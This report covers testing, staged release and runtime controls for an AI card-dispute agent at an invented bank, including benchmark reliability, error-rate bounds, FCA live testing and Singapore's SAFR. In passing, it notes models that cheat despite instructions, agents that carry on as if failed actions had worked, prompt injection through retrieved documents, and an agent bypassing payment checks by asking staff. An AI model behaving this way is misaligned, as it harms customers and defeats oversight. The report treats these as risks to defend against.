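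| Test | Model | Success on one run | Success on every run | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-4o | 61% | 25% (8 runs) | *Beyond pass@1* |
| τ-Banking | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% (4 runs) | Sierra |
| τ-Banking | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% (4 runs) | Sierra |
| 507 business tasks | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% (20 runs) | Li and colleagues |
| 507 business tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% (20 runs) | Li and colleagues |
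| 507 business tasks | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% (20 runs) | Li and colleagues |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are real counterparts of the two invented agents. A bank that compared their single-run scores would see almost no difference. But tasks that GPT-6 Astra solved on every run account for 46.9 points of its 58.3% average, while the tasks Kimi-K3 solved on every run account for only 17.6 points of its own. Kimi-K3's other 40 points come from tasks it solved on only some runs.

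Scores also vary widely between kinds of business. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 69% of the retail tasks but only 8% of the auto insurance ones, so a good average is weak evidence of how an agent will do a job the test didn't include. Scores go out of date quickly too. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking*, which draws on the same banking tasks, ranks Qwen3.8 Max first, at 51.3%, though its set-up may differ from Sierra's.

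Finance benchmarks mostly test how well agents do research. In Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026), agents answer 450 private questions about company filings, and three language models grade each answer against a checklist. The best agent scored 65.4% with partial credit, and no agent passed every check on more than 55.8% of the questions. Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 69.5% on the successor, version 2.1, in late November. For version 2, Vals AI ran each model three times and averaged the scores. The repeated runs make the average more precise, but the average doesn't show whether an agent answers the same questions correctly each time.

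Accounting results are lower. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* reports that the best model fully solved 21.5% of tasks at least once in eight runs. The share it solved in all eight runs can't be higher than that.

These scores don't predict how the dispute agent would do. The simulated users in Li and colleagues' tests cooperate and never change their goal, while some of the bank's customers will lie. The insurance databases hold only 72 rows, so an agent has few similar records to confuse. Li and colleagues also removed tasks with ambiguous goals, which a bank can't do with its customers. But the bank's agent could also do better than the scores suggest, because a bank can write better instructions for one narrow job and block some errors in code. The benchmarks are most useful as a warning about test method, since every row of the table shows a gap between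 passing one run and passing every run.

### Errors over a long task

Nagaraj and Lee's formula for harmful actions over several steps also applies to ordinary errors. If each of twenty steps has a 99% chance of success and the steps are independent, the whole run succeeds 82% of the time (0.99^20). For the whole run to succeed 99% of the time, the agent can make only about one error in 2,000 steps.

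This calculation assumes that any mistake makes the run fail. But a dispute agent that searches for a transaction under the wrong date and finds nothing can try again and still succeed. If the agent corrects 80% of its mistakes before they matter, the rate of uncorrected mistakes per step is 0.2% instead of 1%, and the whole run succeeds 96% of the time. The simple formula therefore underestimates the success rate when the agent gets a clear sign that something went wrong and can still undo it, but an agent that misreads a receipt and refuses the claim gets no such sign.

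Banks shouldn't assume that agents recover well from problems during a task. Li and colleagues sorted failed runs by their main visible fault. Across the models, an average of 80% of failures involved an agent that didn't recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or a failed lookup, and sometimes carried on as if the action had worked. For Claude Opus 5 the share was 96%. These figures cover only failed runs, so they don't show how often agents recovered.

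The formula can also underestimate the success rate because errors cluster in difficult claims. Suppose 10% of claims have a 10% error rate at each step and the rest have none. The average is still 1% per step, but 91% of runs succeed, compared with 82% under the formula. Validators should therefore measure success over whole runs and use the formula only for rough planning.

### What a clean test supports

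Suppose the validators run n independent claims and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes 300 test runs without a serious error, that supports a claim that its serious error rate is below 1%, and 3,000 such runs support "below 0.1%". An agent with a true rate of 1% or more would get through 300 runs without a serious error less than 5% of the time. These figures are upper bounds, not estimates, so the true rate may be much lower.

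For the dispute agent, an error rate of 0.1% still allows two serious errors a day. If the bank wanted evidence of no more than one a week, or one in 14,000 claims, it would need 42,000 clean runs. The main obstacle is likely to be specialists' time rather than computing time. Two specialists decide every test claim, and each spends fifteen minutes on it, so 3,000 claims take 1,500 hours. Deciding 42,000 would take 21,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. A bank can reasonably run enough tests before launch to support a rate of 0.1%, but not one much lower.

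If the validators do find serious errors, the bound rises.

| Serious errors found in n runs | 95% upper bound | Runs needed to support 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 4,750 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 6,300 |

Validators have to fix the number of runs in advance. If an agent has a true failure rate of 1% and its builders are allowed to repeat a 300-run test until no run fails, they have about a 40% chance of a clean result within ten attempts. If the builders change the agent's instructions after a failure, the count should go back to zero, because the earlier runs tested a different agent.

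Only runs in which an error was possible should count towards the bound for that error. The agent can wrongly refuse only valid claims, so if 1,800 of the 3,000 test claims were valid, a clean test supports a wrongful refusal rate below 3/1,800, or 0.17% of valid claims. If only 100 claims involved a foreign currency, the bound for those is 3%. Missing errors during grading also raises the bound. If graders miss one serious error in five, 3,000 apparently clean runs support only a serious error rate below 0.125%.

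### Twenty runs of one claim

The formula assumes independent runs, so it doesn't apply if validators take the easy route to 3,000 runs by running 150 claims 20 times each. Runs of the same claim share whatever makes that claim easy or hard. Suppose the agent always mishandles claims from merchants that trade under two names, which are 1% of all claims, and handles the rest correctly. A random set of 150 claims has a 22% chance of containing none from those merchants. All 3,000 runs would then be free of errors, and the formula would give an upper bound of 0.1% for an agent whose true error rate is 1%.

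Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this. With m runs on each of c claims,

effective number of runs = c × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where ρ measures how alike the results for one claim are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 150 claims, 20 runs each and a ρ of 0.5, the 3,000 runs are worth about 286, and the bound is about 1%. A test with no failures gives the validators no way to estimate ρ. The cautious choice is therefore to set it at 1 and count 150 runs, which gives a bound of 2%.

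Li and colleagues ran each of 507 tasks 20 times, but the repeats hardly improved their estimate of Claude Opus 5's average score. The average was 66.5%, with a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, which they calculated by resampling whole tasks and keeping each task's 20 runs together. Running each task only once would have given a standard error of about 2.1 points. The other 9,633 runs were useful for showing how consistent the model was.

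Different claims can be related too. If a language model writes 3,000 test claims from 60 templates, they may provide little more evidence than 60 claims would. Real claims from a single week may all reflect the same outage at one large merchant. Validators should sample across months, merchants and types of claim. For the dispute agent, they could run 3,000 different claims once each to get the bound, then run 200 of those another 28 times to measure consistency. Specialists don't need to make any further decisions for the repeats, because the right answers are already on file.

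### When live claims differ from test claims

All these calculations assume that live claims resemble the test claims, and they never do completely. A merchant changes its billing name, a new kind of fraud appears, or the bank launches a card with different terms. Let u be the share of live claims unlike anything in the test, and q the agent's error rate on them. Then

live error rate = (1 − u) × p + u × q

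Suppose 3,000 clean runs have put p below 0.1%, 5% of live claims are of a new kind, and the agent makes serious errors on 2% of those. The live rate of serious errors could then be as high as 0.195%, or nearly four a day instead of two. Ten times as many test runs of familiar claims would lower that limit only to about 0.11%, because they don't test the new kind. The bank also doesn't know q, which this example assumes is 2%. If the agent made a serious error on every new claim, the live rate could exceed 5%.

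Testing an agent on past cases can overstate its performance. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which trading agents' Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to risk, fell by 51% to 62% once the agents traded in periods after their base models' training data ended. That training data probably included how the earlier markets turned out. A bank's private dispute files are unlikely to be in a base model's training data, but the data may cover the merchants and scams of past years better than this month's.

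The objection is most serious for fraud. The bound applies to claims drawn at random, but fraudsters choose which claims to submit, so u and q can rise together.

A serious error in a realistic test is a good reason to delay the launch, even if live claims will differ somewhat. A clean test is weaker evidence because it supports the agent only on the kinds of claims that the test covered. The bank should therefore report the bound together with an estimate of u. To estimate u, specialists can take 800 claims that staff handled last month and look for a similar claim in the test set for each. If 40 have no match, u is about 5%. This estimate will go out of date, so the bank also needs evidence from live claims, starting with a small number that the agent handles under close supervision.

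## Releasing an agent in stages

A bank can gather evidence from live claims with little risk to customers by widening the agent's authority in stages. In April 2026, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) held a workshop on testing such systems, attended by more than 30 people from banks, insurers and regulators. In an anonymous poll, participants rated failures that appear only in live, interconnected systems as the most underestimated risk, according to Goel's *Evaluating Emerging AI Systems in Financial Services*. One approach they discussed was to start with tight restrictions and relax them as confidence grows.

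### Five stages for the dispute agent

The invented bank sets the conditions for each stage before the agent enters it.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to leave | Who decides | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Act on copied accounts | 3,000 different claims with no serious error | Validators | Any serious error |
| Running beside staff | Decide live claims, with no effect on customers | 3,000 live claims with no serious error, after specialists settle every disagreement | Validators | A serious error, or many claims unlike the test cases |
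| Approval pilot | Propose actions on 200 claims a day, which a specialist must approve | 3,000 proposals with no serious error, then one billing cycle for complaints | Chief risk officer, if validators agree | A serious error, even if the specialist stopped it |
| Sampled pilot | Act alone on 1,000 claims a day, of which staff review 200 | 3,000 reviewed claims with no serious error, then one billing cycle | Chief risk officer, if validators agree | A serious error or an unexplained rise in complaints |
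| Wider authority | Act within its limits on all 2,000 claims a day | No further stage; review continues | Chief risk officer can narrow the limits | A serious error or any condition for suspension |

The head of card disputes can stop the agent at any stage but can't promote it.

Offline tests are the safest way to see how an agent handles hidden instructions, failed payments and other dangerous cases, but they can't show which claims will arrive next month or how the bank's real systems will behave on a busy day.

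The bank also has to scale its automatic limits to each stage. It suspends the agent if credits pass $250,000 in a day, but the approval pilot's 200 claims could total only $100,000 at the $500 maximum, so that limit could never take effect. Keeping the same allowance of $125 per claim gives a limit of $25,000 for 200 claims and $125,000 for 1,000.

### Running beside staff

In shadow mode, an agent works on each live claim while a specialist decides the same claim as usual. The bank replaces the agent's tools for paying credits, refusing claims and requesting documents with versions that only record what the agent tried to do. It keeps the agent's answer from the specialist because it might influence her, and keeps her notes from the agent because they might give the answer away.

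The bank learns how the agent handles current merchants, incomplete records and actual customer letters. It learns much less about what would happen after the agent contacted someone. Suppose a customer disputes a charge for a cancelled hotel booking. The agent proposes asking her for the cancellation number, but the specialist phones the hotel instead. Nobody sends the agent's question, so the bank can't tell whether the customer would have understood it, found the number or given up. The hotel's reply doesn't show this either, because it answers the specialist's question.

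If 30% of claims need a document request, the bank gets complete runs on only 1,400 of its 2,000 daily claims, and those are probably the easier ones. It also can't observe a customer appealing the agent's refusal, or a fraudster trying again with different wording.

The specialists' decisions are an imperfect standard too. Suppose the agent and the specialists each get 3% of claims wrong, their errors are independent, and every claim is either valid or invalid. They will disagree on 2 × 0.03 × 0.97, or 5.8%, of claims. A bank that counted every disagreement as the agent's error would estimate the agent's error rate at almost twice the true figure, and even a perfect agent would appear to be wrong 3% of the time. The agent and the specialists would also both be wrong on 0.09% of claims, or about two a day, and the bank would not find these errors by comparing their decisions.

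It is optimistic to assume that the agent and the specialists make mistakes independently, because the agent's instructions probably come from the specialists' own manual. If the manual misstates the rule on cancelled bookings, both will refuse the same valid claims.

The agent and the first specialist would disagree on about 116 claims a day. Other specialists can decide each of these again without knowing who gave which answer. This takes 29 hours, or nearly four people's working day. They should also check a random sample of the claims on which the agent and the first specialist agreed. This review would still be imperfect. Goel reports that workshop participants questioned whether human judgement should be the gold standard, because evaluators often disagree and need detailed instructions and lists of unusual cases to be consistent.

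### Pilots with real customers

In the approval pilot, customers receive the agent's questions and letters for the first time, after a specialist approves each one. The bank can now see whether customers send the right documents and whether the payment system accepts the agent's requests. It should choose the 200 daily claims at random, because if the disputes team picks simple ones, a good result won't apply to the rest.

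The number of proposals that specialists approve is a poor measure of the agent's accuracy, because a specialist in a hurry may approve a wrongful refusal. A second specialist should therefore decide the same claims without seeing the proposals. This takes 50 hours a day, the work of six or seven people, which is one reason to keep the pilot small. The approval pilot also can't show what happens when nobody corrects the agent, because specialists keep the errors they notice from reaching customers.

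The sampled pilot does show this, at some risk to customers. If staff review one claim in five, chosen at random, they will miss four serious errors on average before finding one. If the agent handles 1,000 claims a day and makes serious errors on 0.1% of them, it would make about one a day, and staff would take about five days to find the first. When a reviewer finds a serious error, the bank should correct that claim and search all the agent's earlier decisions for the same fault.

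### What 3,000 live claims can support

If the bank checked every claim, it would take a day and a half to check 3,000 at 2,000 claims a day, and fifteen days at 200 a day. The slower schedule gives better evidence from the same number of claims, because a day and a half might include one merchant's outage and no weekend. It also exposes fewer customers to a fault before anyone finds it. Neither schedule leaves enough time for customers to receive a refusal and object, so the bank waits another billing cycle.

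By the 3/n bound, a clean result supports an upper limit of 0.1% on the serious error rate, or two serious errors a day at full volume. That is enough for the bank to move the agent up one stage for the kinds of claims it has checked, but it doesn't justify ending review. Supporting a limit of one serious error a week would take 42,000 clean reviews, or 210 days at 200 a day.

One serious error raises the upper bound to about 0.16%, or three errors a day, so the agent can't move to the next stage. If nothing about the agent changes, the bank could check another 1,750 claims, for a total of 4,750, the number needed to support a bound of 0.1% with one error. The plan has to include this extension from the start, and allowing it weakens the test. An agent whose true error rate is exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing the original test, but a 7.6% chance with the extension. More often, the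 builders will find the cause and change the agent. The count then returns to zero, and the agent goes back to offline tests.

Good agents will often fail this test. An agent whose true rate of serious errors is 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 claims without one. At 0.01%, the chance is 74%. If a bank overreacts to every failure, its staff will have a reason to reclassify serious errors as ordinary ones, so managers should expect some failures and allow time for them.

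Panellists at the workshop warned that if tests take too long, business teams may bypass model risk management. The bank can shorten the work by preparing test cases and reviewers early, but this won't make customer complaints arrive any sooner.

### The FCA's AI Live Testing

The FCA's AI Live Testing programme is for firms about to move from tests to real customers. Towers, who leads the FCA's advanced analytics and data science unit, describes it in *AI Live Testing* (2026) as a way out of "POC paralysis", in which a proof of concept works but never becomes a product. Applicants need a mature proof of concept and a plan to deploy it soon. Their use case must also be material and relevant to financial services, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA applications for AI Live Testing are now open* (2025).

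The first group began testing in October 2025 and included Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl. FCA (2026) lists eight firms in the second group, which began testing in April 2026: Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Lloyds Banking Group (through Scottish Widows), Palindrome and UBS. Their use cases include agentic payments, money-laundering detection, identity checks and support for people choosing investments.

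Each firm goes through three phases: discovery, validation of its testing framework, and testing of the AI system. The FCA's staff advise on regulation, and Advai, a London company that tests AI, gives technical help. They examine the whole system, including the setting, the firm's governance, the role of people, and the controls on inputs and outputs. For the dispute agent, that would mean testing the base model together with the $500 block and the handover to specialists. The programme also explores "output-driven validation", according to the FCA's *FS25/5* (2025). The term seems to mean judging a system mainly by its results, which would suit base models that a bank can't inspect.

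The second group's tests finish at the end of 2026, and the FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice drawn partly from AI Live Testing. A summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) lists three main subjects: governance and accountability, operational resilience, and the treatment of customers, especially vulnerable ones. The FCA also sees a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers, according to *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026). A bank can use the FCA's examples to design a pilot, but it still has to choose the error rate at which the agent may move to the next stage.

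Firms had asked for help with that choice. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) collects 67 responses, 15 of them from regulated firms. Respondents asked whether 90% accuracy is enough or 95% is necessary, and whether an AI system must match a person or do much better. They also asked whether results would hold up with real customers. The 2027 evaluation may answer some of these questions, but it will cover firms that applied and that the FCA selected, and these are probably better prepared than most.

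### Pilots at banks

Banks have published few details of how they moved an agent from one stage to the next, or what evidence they relied on. CeFPro Connect, a site for risk professionals, reported that Lloyds gave employees a pilot version of a tool meant to help consumers manage their money, and that NatWest was piloting agentic AI to speed up complaints handling. Testing on employees limits the harm to customers and gives the bank feedback from people it can easily interview. But employees know how the bank works and have little reason to defraud it, so they are a poor substitute for the customers who would use a dispute agent.

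BMO's Agent Assist and Bank of America's EricaAssist also give their output to an employee, much as the dispute agent does in its approval pilot. For those banks, this may be a permanent arrangement rather than a stage.

A pilot should also show whether the agent is worth keeping. The research firm Gartner expects companies across industries to cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs and unclear business value, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). If reviewing 200 claims a day takes six or seven specialists and handling exceptions takes another 40, the agent has replaced about 16 of the 63 people the bank would otherwise need. The savings may not cover the cost of the base model, the tests and the staff who monitor the agent.

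### Use before validation is complete

The Federal Reserve's April guidance allows a bank with an urgent need to use a conventional model before validation is complete, provided the bank warns users and adds limits or closer monitoring. It neither permits nor forbids this for agents.

These precautions suit a credit score better than an agent that acts. A loan officer who knows that a new score is unreliable for self-employed applicants can ignore it for those applicants. When an agent refuses claims on its own, nobody reviews the decision before it reaches the customer, so nobody can act on a warning. Closer monitoring helps only after the agent has acted. Limits still work if code enforces them, but a $500 limit on credits doesn't prevent wrongful refusals.

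Suppose a data breach at a large retailer raises the bank's disputes from 2,000 to 5,000 a day. The agent has passed its offline tests but hasn't yet run alongside staff. The 63 specialists can clear about 2,000 disputes a day, so the backlog grows by about 3,000 a day as legal deadlines approach. The bank could let the agent gather records and draft decisions while specialists keep the final say. If that cut their time per claim from fifteen minutes to six, they could clear 5,040 a day, but the bank would have to check that six minutes is enough for a proper decision. It could also let the agent credit claims below $50 without approval but never refuse one, so that most mistakes would cost the bank money rather than the customer.

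Delay can harm customers too, which is the best argument for earlier release. If specialists wrongly refuse 20 claims a day and the agent would wrongly refuse two, a 30-day delay causes 540 extra wrongful refusals. One firm told the FCA that people expect AI to be nearly perfect even where it would outperform staff, and that standard can keep a better system out of use. But the bank doesn't know how many claims the agent would wrongly refuse until it has tested it. The agent could also repeat one fault across hundreds of claims, whereas specialists' mistakes are scattered.

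Some of the evidence needed to validate an agent comes only from customers' responses, so no bank can finish validation before the agent's first live use. Validators can approve the agent for one stage at a time. Urgent need may justify a shorter stage or a narrower job, but not letting an agent refuse claims on its own before anyone has seen how it handles live ones.

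## Permissions and checks on each action

If the invented bank only writes the $500 limit into its agent's instructions, the limit holds only as long as the base model follows them. Kouremetis found that some models still cheated even when given harsh instructions. Szpruch, Sudjianto and colleagues (2026) call such limits advisory in *Scalable Runtime Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Services*. The bank therefore has to enforce its limits in systems that the agent can't change.

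### The agent's own identity and access

*Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) proposes giving every running copy of an agent its own registered identity, with a stated purpose, a current status and a named person who answers for it. If the bank runs fifty copies of the dispute agent to keep up with the queue and one misbehaves, staff can cut off that copy and trace everything it did. Lending the agent a specialist's login would be the quickest way to connect it to the bank's systems, but it would then have all her permissions, and the logs would show its credits as hers.

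Least access means that an agent gets only the permissions its job requires. The dispute agent needs to read transactions and post credits, but not to change an address. The bank can also narrow access for each run. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) does this in a test where a voice agent answers a utility company's billing line. The agent's account tools do not work until the caller has given an account number, a full name and one further detail, such as the last bill amount. After that, the tools open only the verified account, even if the model enters a different account number. The bank's intake system could likewise set the customer at the start of each run, so that the transaction lookup has no field where the agent could enter another customer's number.

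Access limits don't control what an agent writes. The utility's verification tool never reveals which detail was wrong, but the model can still invent an answer and tell the caller. The dispute agent could promise a refund it has no power to pay.

### Separating the proposal from the payment

In Gong and colleagues' design, an agent can only propose an action, and separate software with fixed rules decides whether to allow it. Suppose the dispute agent proposes a $180 credit. The software checks the agent's identity, the claim, the limits and any approval the bank requires. If these pass, it issues an authorisation that covers only a $180 credit to this customer's account for this claim and expires after five minutes. The payment system verifies the authorisation and rejects it if anyone has changed the amount or the account.

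The payment system marks the authorisation as used when it posts the credit, so an agent that tries again after a dropped connection can't pay the customer twice.

Gong and colleagues tested the design on 48 invented cases from treasury, trade finance, lending and investment. In 36 of them, the proposed action was faulty, such as a swapped recipient, an expired mandate or a repeated payment. An agent with direct access to payments carried out all 36. When common checks ran in the same software that coordinated the agent, 20 got through, and with the separate check none did.

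The test did not involve a language model, and the perfect score was expected because the design includes a mechanism against each kind of attack. The test therefore shows that the code does what its designers intended, but not how well it would withstand an inventive attacker. It is also weak evidence about false blocks. The separate check accepted all eight legitimate actions, but even if those were a random sample of real ones, that result would be consistent with a false-block rate as high as 31%.

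The separation protects the bank only if the check covers every way the agent can cause money to move. If the agent can e-mail the payments team to ask for a manual credit, and the team usually agrees, the agent can bypass the check. The bank's security staff should look for such routes through people as well as software.

### Limits on each credit and on the total

Small actions can add up to large damage. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) gives the example of a series of transfers that each stay below a regulatory threshold but together amount to fraud.

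Since the $500 limit alone would allow $1 million a day, the bank already suspends the agent if credits pass $250,000. To keep the total from passing that figure at all, the action check must block any credit that would break the cap, and reserve the amount of each credit as it authorises it. Otherwise two runs could each read a total of $249,900, propose an $80 credit and pass the check, although only one of the credits fits under the cap.

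On an ordinary day, if 60% of claims are valid, the agent pays about 1,200 credits averaging $120, or $144,000. The fraud described earlier, in which 200 claims each produce a $500 credit, would add $100,000 and still fit under the cap. A threshold of $170,000 would catch it. If individual credits have a standard deviation of $120 and claims are independent, the daily total has a standard deviation of about $5,000, so $170,000 would be far outside the normal range. But claims aren't fully independent, and a large merchant's billing error could produce enough valid claims to push the total past $170,000. The bank can therefore alert a person at $170,000 and keep the hard stop at $250,000.

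The bank also needs a cap per customer. One customer who files twenty false claims of $500 could take $10,000 without moving the daily total much. The invented bank lets the agent credit each customer up to $1,000 in any 30 days and sends further claims to a specialist. Some honest customers will also be sent to a specialist, such as a cardholder whose stolen card paid for a dozen purchases, but a person should probably look at that case anyway. The cap doesn't help against 200 customers who each use the same trick once, so the bank could also limit the number of credits above $450 in an hour.

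Dollar limits don't prevent wrongful refusals, and can cause them if the software treats a blocked credit as a refused claim. When a limit blocks a credit, the claim has to go to a specialist, and its legal deadline keeps running. The bank can also cap refusals. For example, once the agent has refused ten claims about one merchant in a day, the check can refer any more that day to a person. A misreading of that merchant's records would then cause at most ten wrongful refusals a day instead of hundreds.

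Whether an action breaks a rule can also depend on what the agent has already read. In an example from *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), an agent reads an overview of a business partner and an internal quarterly financial report, then proposes to send a summary of both to an outside contact. Reading the report and writing to the contact may each be allowed on their own. The paper's check keeps a list of what the agent has read during the session. Before any action other than reading, it applies the action to a copy of the records, tests whether the result would break a rule, and allows the action, blocks it or asks for clarification.

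### Singapore's SAFR white paper

On 3 July 2026, MAS published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), an industry white paper on checking agents' actions before they take effect. According to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*, MAS developed it with companies including Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa. SAFR is for agents that act on their own, for instance by initiating payments, submitting trades, approving credit or settling insurance claims.

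Under SAFR, every proposed action comes with a "governance envelope", a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI* describes four components that work with this record. The first verifies the agent's identity against a register before any other check. The second is a rulebook that can combine the firm's policies, regulatory requirements, product rules and customer instructions. The third, a "disposition engine", compares the action with the relevant rules and assigns one of four outcomes. The fourth is an audit log that stores the decision so that any alteration leaves a trace.

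| Outcome | Effect | Example for the dispute agent |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-execute | The action goes ahead | A $180 credit within every limit |
| Observe | The action goes ahead, with a flag for monitoring | A $470 credit for a merchant the bank has not seen before |
| Escalate | The action waits for a person's approval | A $300 credit to a customer who has received $900 this month |
| Deny | The action does not happen | A $700 credit |

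Only "escalate" brings in a person before the action. "Observe" is a poor choice for payments that the bank can't recover, because the money is gone by the time anyone reads the flag. Each firm writes its own rules, so the invented bank would still have to set its own caps.

The log records the proposed action, the rules applied and the outcome, according to Fintech News Singapore. An auditor could use it to confirm that the $500 rule ran on a given credit. The agent's stated reason is less reliable, so Gong and colleagues have the rule-based software issue a reason code for each decision and accept only that code as the explanation for an authorisation.

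Firms can install SAFR by building the agent to produce the record before each action, or by putting a gateway in front of existing agents to intercept their calls to other systems. A gateway is easier to add to a vendor's agent and harder to bypass, but an intercepted call may contain only an amount and an account number, with no reason or evidence for the action.

Firms have applied SAFR to payments and treasury operations, wealth management, and client engagement. Fintech News Singapore lists examples from Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, OCBC and Bank of Singapore, and Manulife. Rajah & Tann Asia describes only the payment and treasury agents as executing transactions. The wealth management agents review documents and write assessments, and the client engagement agents draft material for staff. The wealth management and client engagement trials therefore offer little evidence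 about agents that move money.

PYMNTS writes that MAS is "asking banks" to make these checks, which overstates SAFR's status. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and it does not anticipate future ones. Charltons Quantum's *MAS and Industry Publish SAFR White Paper Setting Runtime Safeguards* nevertheless advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about it. Its reason is that MAS's earlier work with industry on AI, beginning with fairness principles in 2018, also started as voluntary and now shapes MAS's discussions with firms. That is a reasonable forecast, but it doesn't oblige firms to use SAFR. MAS's AI guidelines do set expectations and cover agents, and SAFR is one way for a firm to apply them.

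### Checking each step of a credit memo

SAFR tests each action as the agent proposes it. Szpruch and colleagues also fix the order of the steps. In their example, a company applies for a revolving credit facility, a loan it can draw and repay repeatedly, and an agent writes the memo the bank will base its decision on.

| Step | Condition for going on | Example of an error it stops |
|---|---|---|
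| Retrieve the accounts | An approved source, with data no more than 18 months old | The agent uses accounts that are 26 months old |
| Calculate the ratios | Ordinary code gets the same result | Double-counted earnings give a coverage ratio of 2.82 instead of 1.82 |
| Draft the memo | Verified evidence supports every claim | The memo contains a claim with no source |
| Obtain approval | The log holds an authenticated approval | Someone writes "approval confirmed verbally" |
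| Release the memo | The approval step is complete | A retrieved document falsely states that the credit committee has approved |

The coverage ratio compares a company's earnings with its debt costs. If the bank required a ratio of at least 2.0, the wrong figure of 2.82 would make a failing applicant pass. Szpruch and colleagues argue that a second language model might well miss this error, because it judges whether text looks plausible and 2.82 is a plausible ratio.

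Szpruch and colleagues write the workflow as a function δ(s, a), which gives the next state when the agent takes action a in state s. While a memo is still a draft, δ has no value for "release", so the software cannot release the memo, even if a hidden instruction in a document tells the agent to do so.

A hidden instruction could still slant the memo, for example by getting the agent to praise the borrower's management. Preventing this depends on the drafting check, the weakest of the five. Judging whether a source supports a sentence requires interpreting meaning, and Szpruch and colleagues reject language models as the binding check on such questions. They would instead use formal reasoning over structured data, but someone would first have to translate the memo's claims into that form, which is easy for ratios but not for a claim like "management has a credible plan".

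The invented bank could use part of this design by preventing the agent from refusing a claim until it has looked up the disputed transaction. It shouldn't set every step in advance, because a dispute agent that always follows the same path has little advantage over ordinary software.

### A refusal that passes every check

A customer books two rooms at the same hotel for the same weekend, one for herself and one for her parents. She cancels her own room, but the hotel still charges her $180 for it. When she disputes the charge, the hotel replies that the guest stayed both nights, which is true of her parents. The agent refuses the claim and explains that the hotel has confirmed the stay.

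The bank wrongly refused a valid claim even though the agent passed every check. The agent opened only the customer's records, looked up the transaction before refusing, gave a reason that matched the file and met the deadline. It had refused no other claim about the hotel that day.

The bank should add a rule that booking numbers must match, but it can do so only after someone has thought of the problem. Charltons Quantum compares SAFR's checkpoint to four-eyes approval, in which a second person must agree to an action. The comparison overstates what the checkpoint can do, because a second person might notice the parents' booking without any rule about bookings.

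Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, would reserve checks at the moment of action for controls that are observable, determinate and time-sensitive. The $500 limit meets all three conditions because software can read the amount, the answer is yes or no, and the check has to come before the payment. Whether the agent investigated a claim reasonably is not determinate, and neither is suitability, meaning whether an investment fits a particular client. A broker's software can block a fund that is riskier than the client's stated tolerance, but it can't determine how much weight to give her remark that she may buy a house next year.

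Fairness between groups does not meet the observability criterion, because no single decision shows a gap like the one de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues simulated.

### Delay, false blocks and outages

Checking each action adds negligible delay when an agent handles disputes. If a run has twelve steps and each check takes 50 milliseconds, the checks add 0.6 seconds. The same delay could make a trading agent useless, so a firm may have to give it a small budget in advance and check only the total.

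*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a prototype that turns a lender's written policies into rules and tests loan applications against them. It caught most of the known exceptions to policy, but it also raised false alarms and tended to interpret the policies conservatively, which left staff with more cases to follow up. According to the paper, this is generally better than missing a violation, which is probably true when a person will read the loan file anyway.

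The balance is less clear for the dispute agent. If the check wrongly refers 2% of sound decisions, specialists receive about 40 extra claims a day, or ten hours of work. If the agent also makes two serious errors a day and the check catches both, about 95% of its referrals are false alarms. At a false-referral rate of 10%, the extra work rises to 50 hours a day. Customers with valid claims also wait longer for their money.

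The check can also fail, and Gong and colleagues want actions to stop when the software can't verify a limit or an approval. This is the safe choice for payments, but at the invented bank an outage would send all 2,000 daily claims to specialists. Gong and colleagues therefore advise firms to document a manual procedure in advance, including who may authorise payments and how staff will reconcile them later. Otherwise, staff under pressure will probably bypass the check.

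Banks don't have to build all these controls themselves. Fiserv, which sells software to banks, launched a system called agentOS in May 2026 for running and controlling agents. PYMNTS reported in August that six banks had helped build it and two institutions were running a test version.

### Customers' own agents

If a customer's own agent logs in with her password, the bank may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. In October 2026, four large US banks let outside agents see accounts but not move money on their own, a limit the banks could enforce without trusting the agent.

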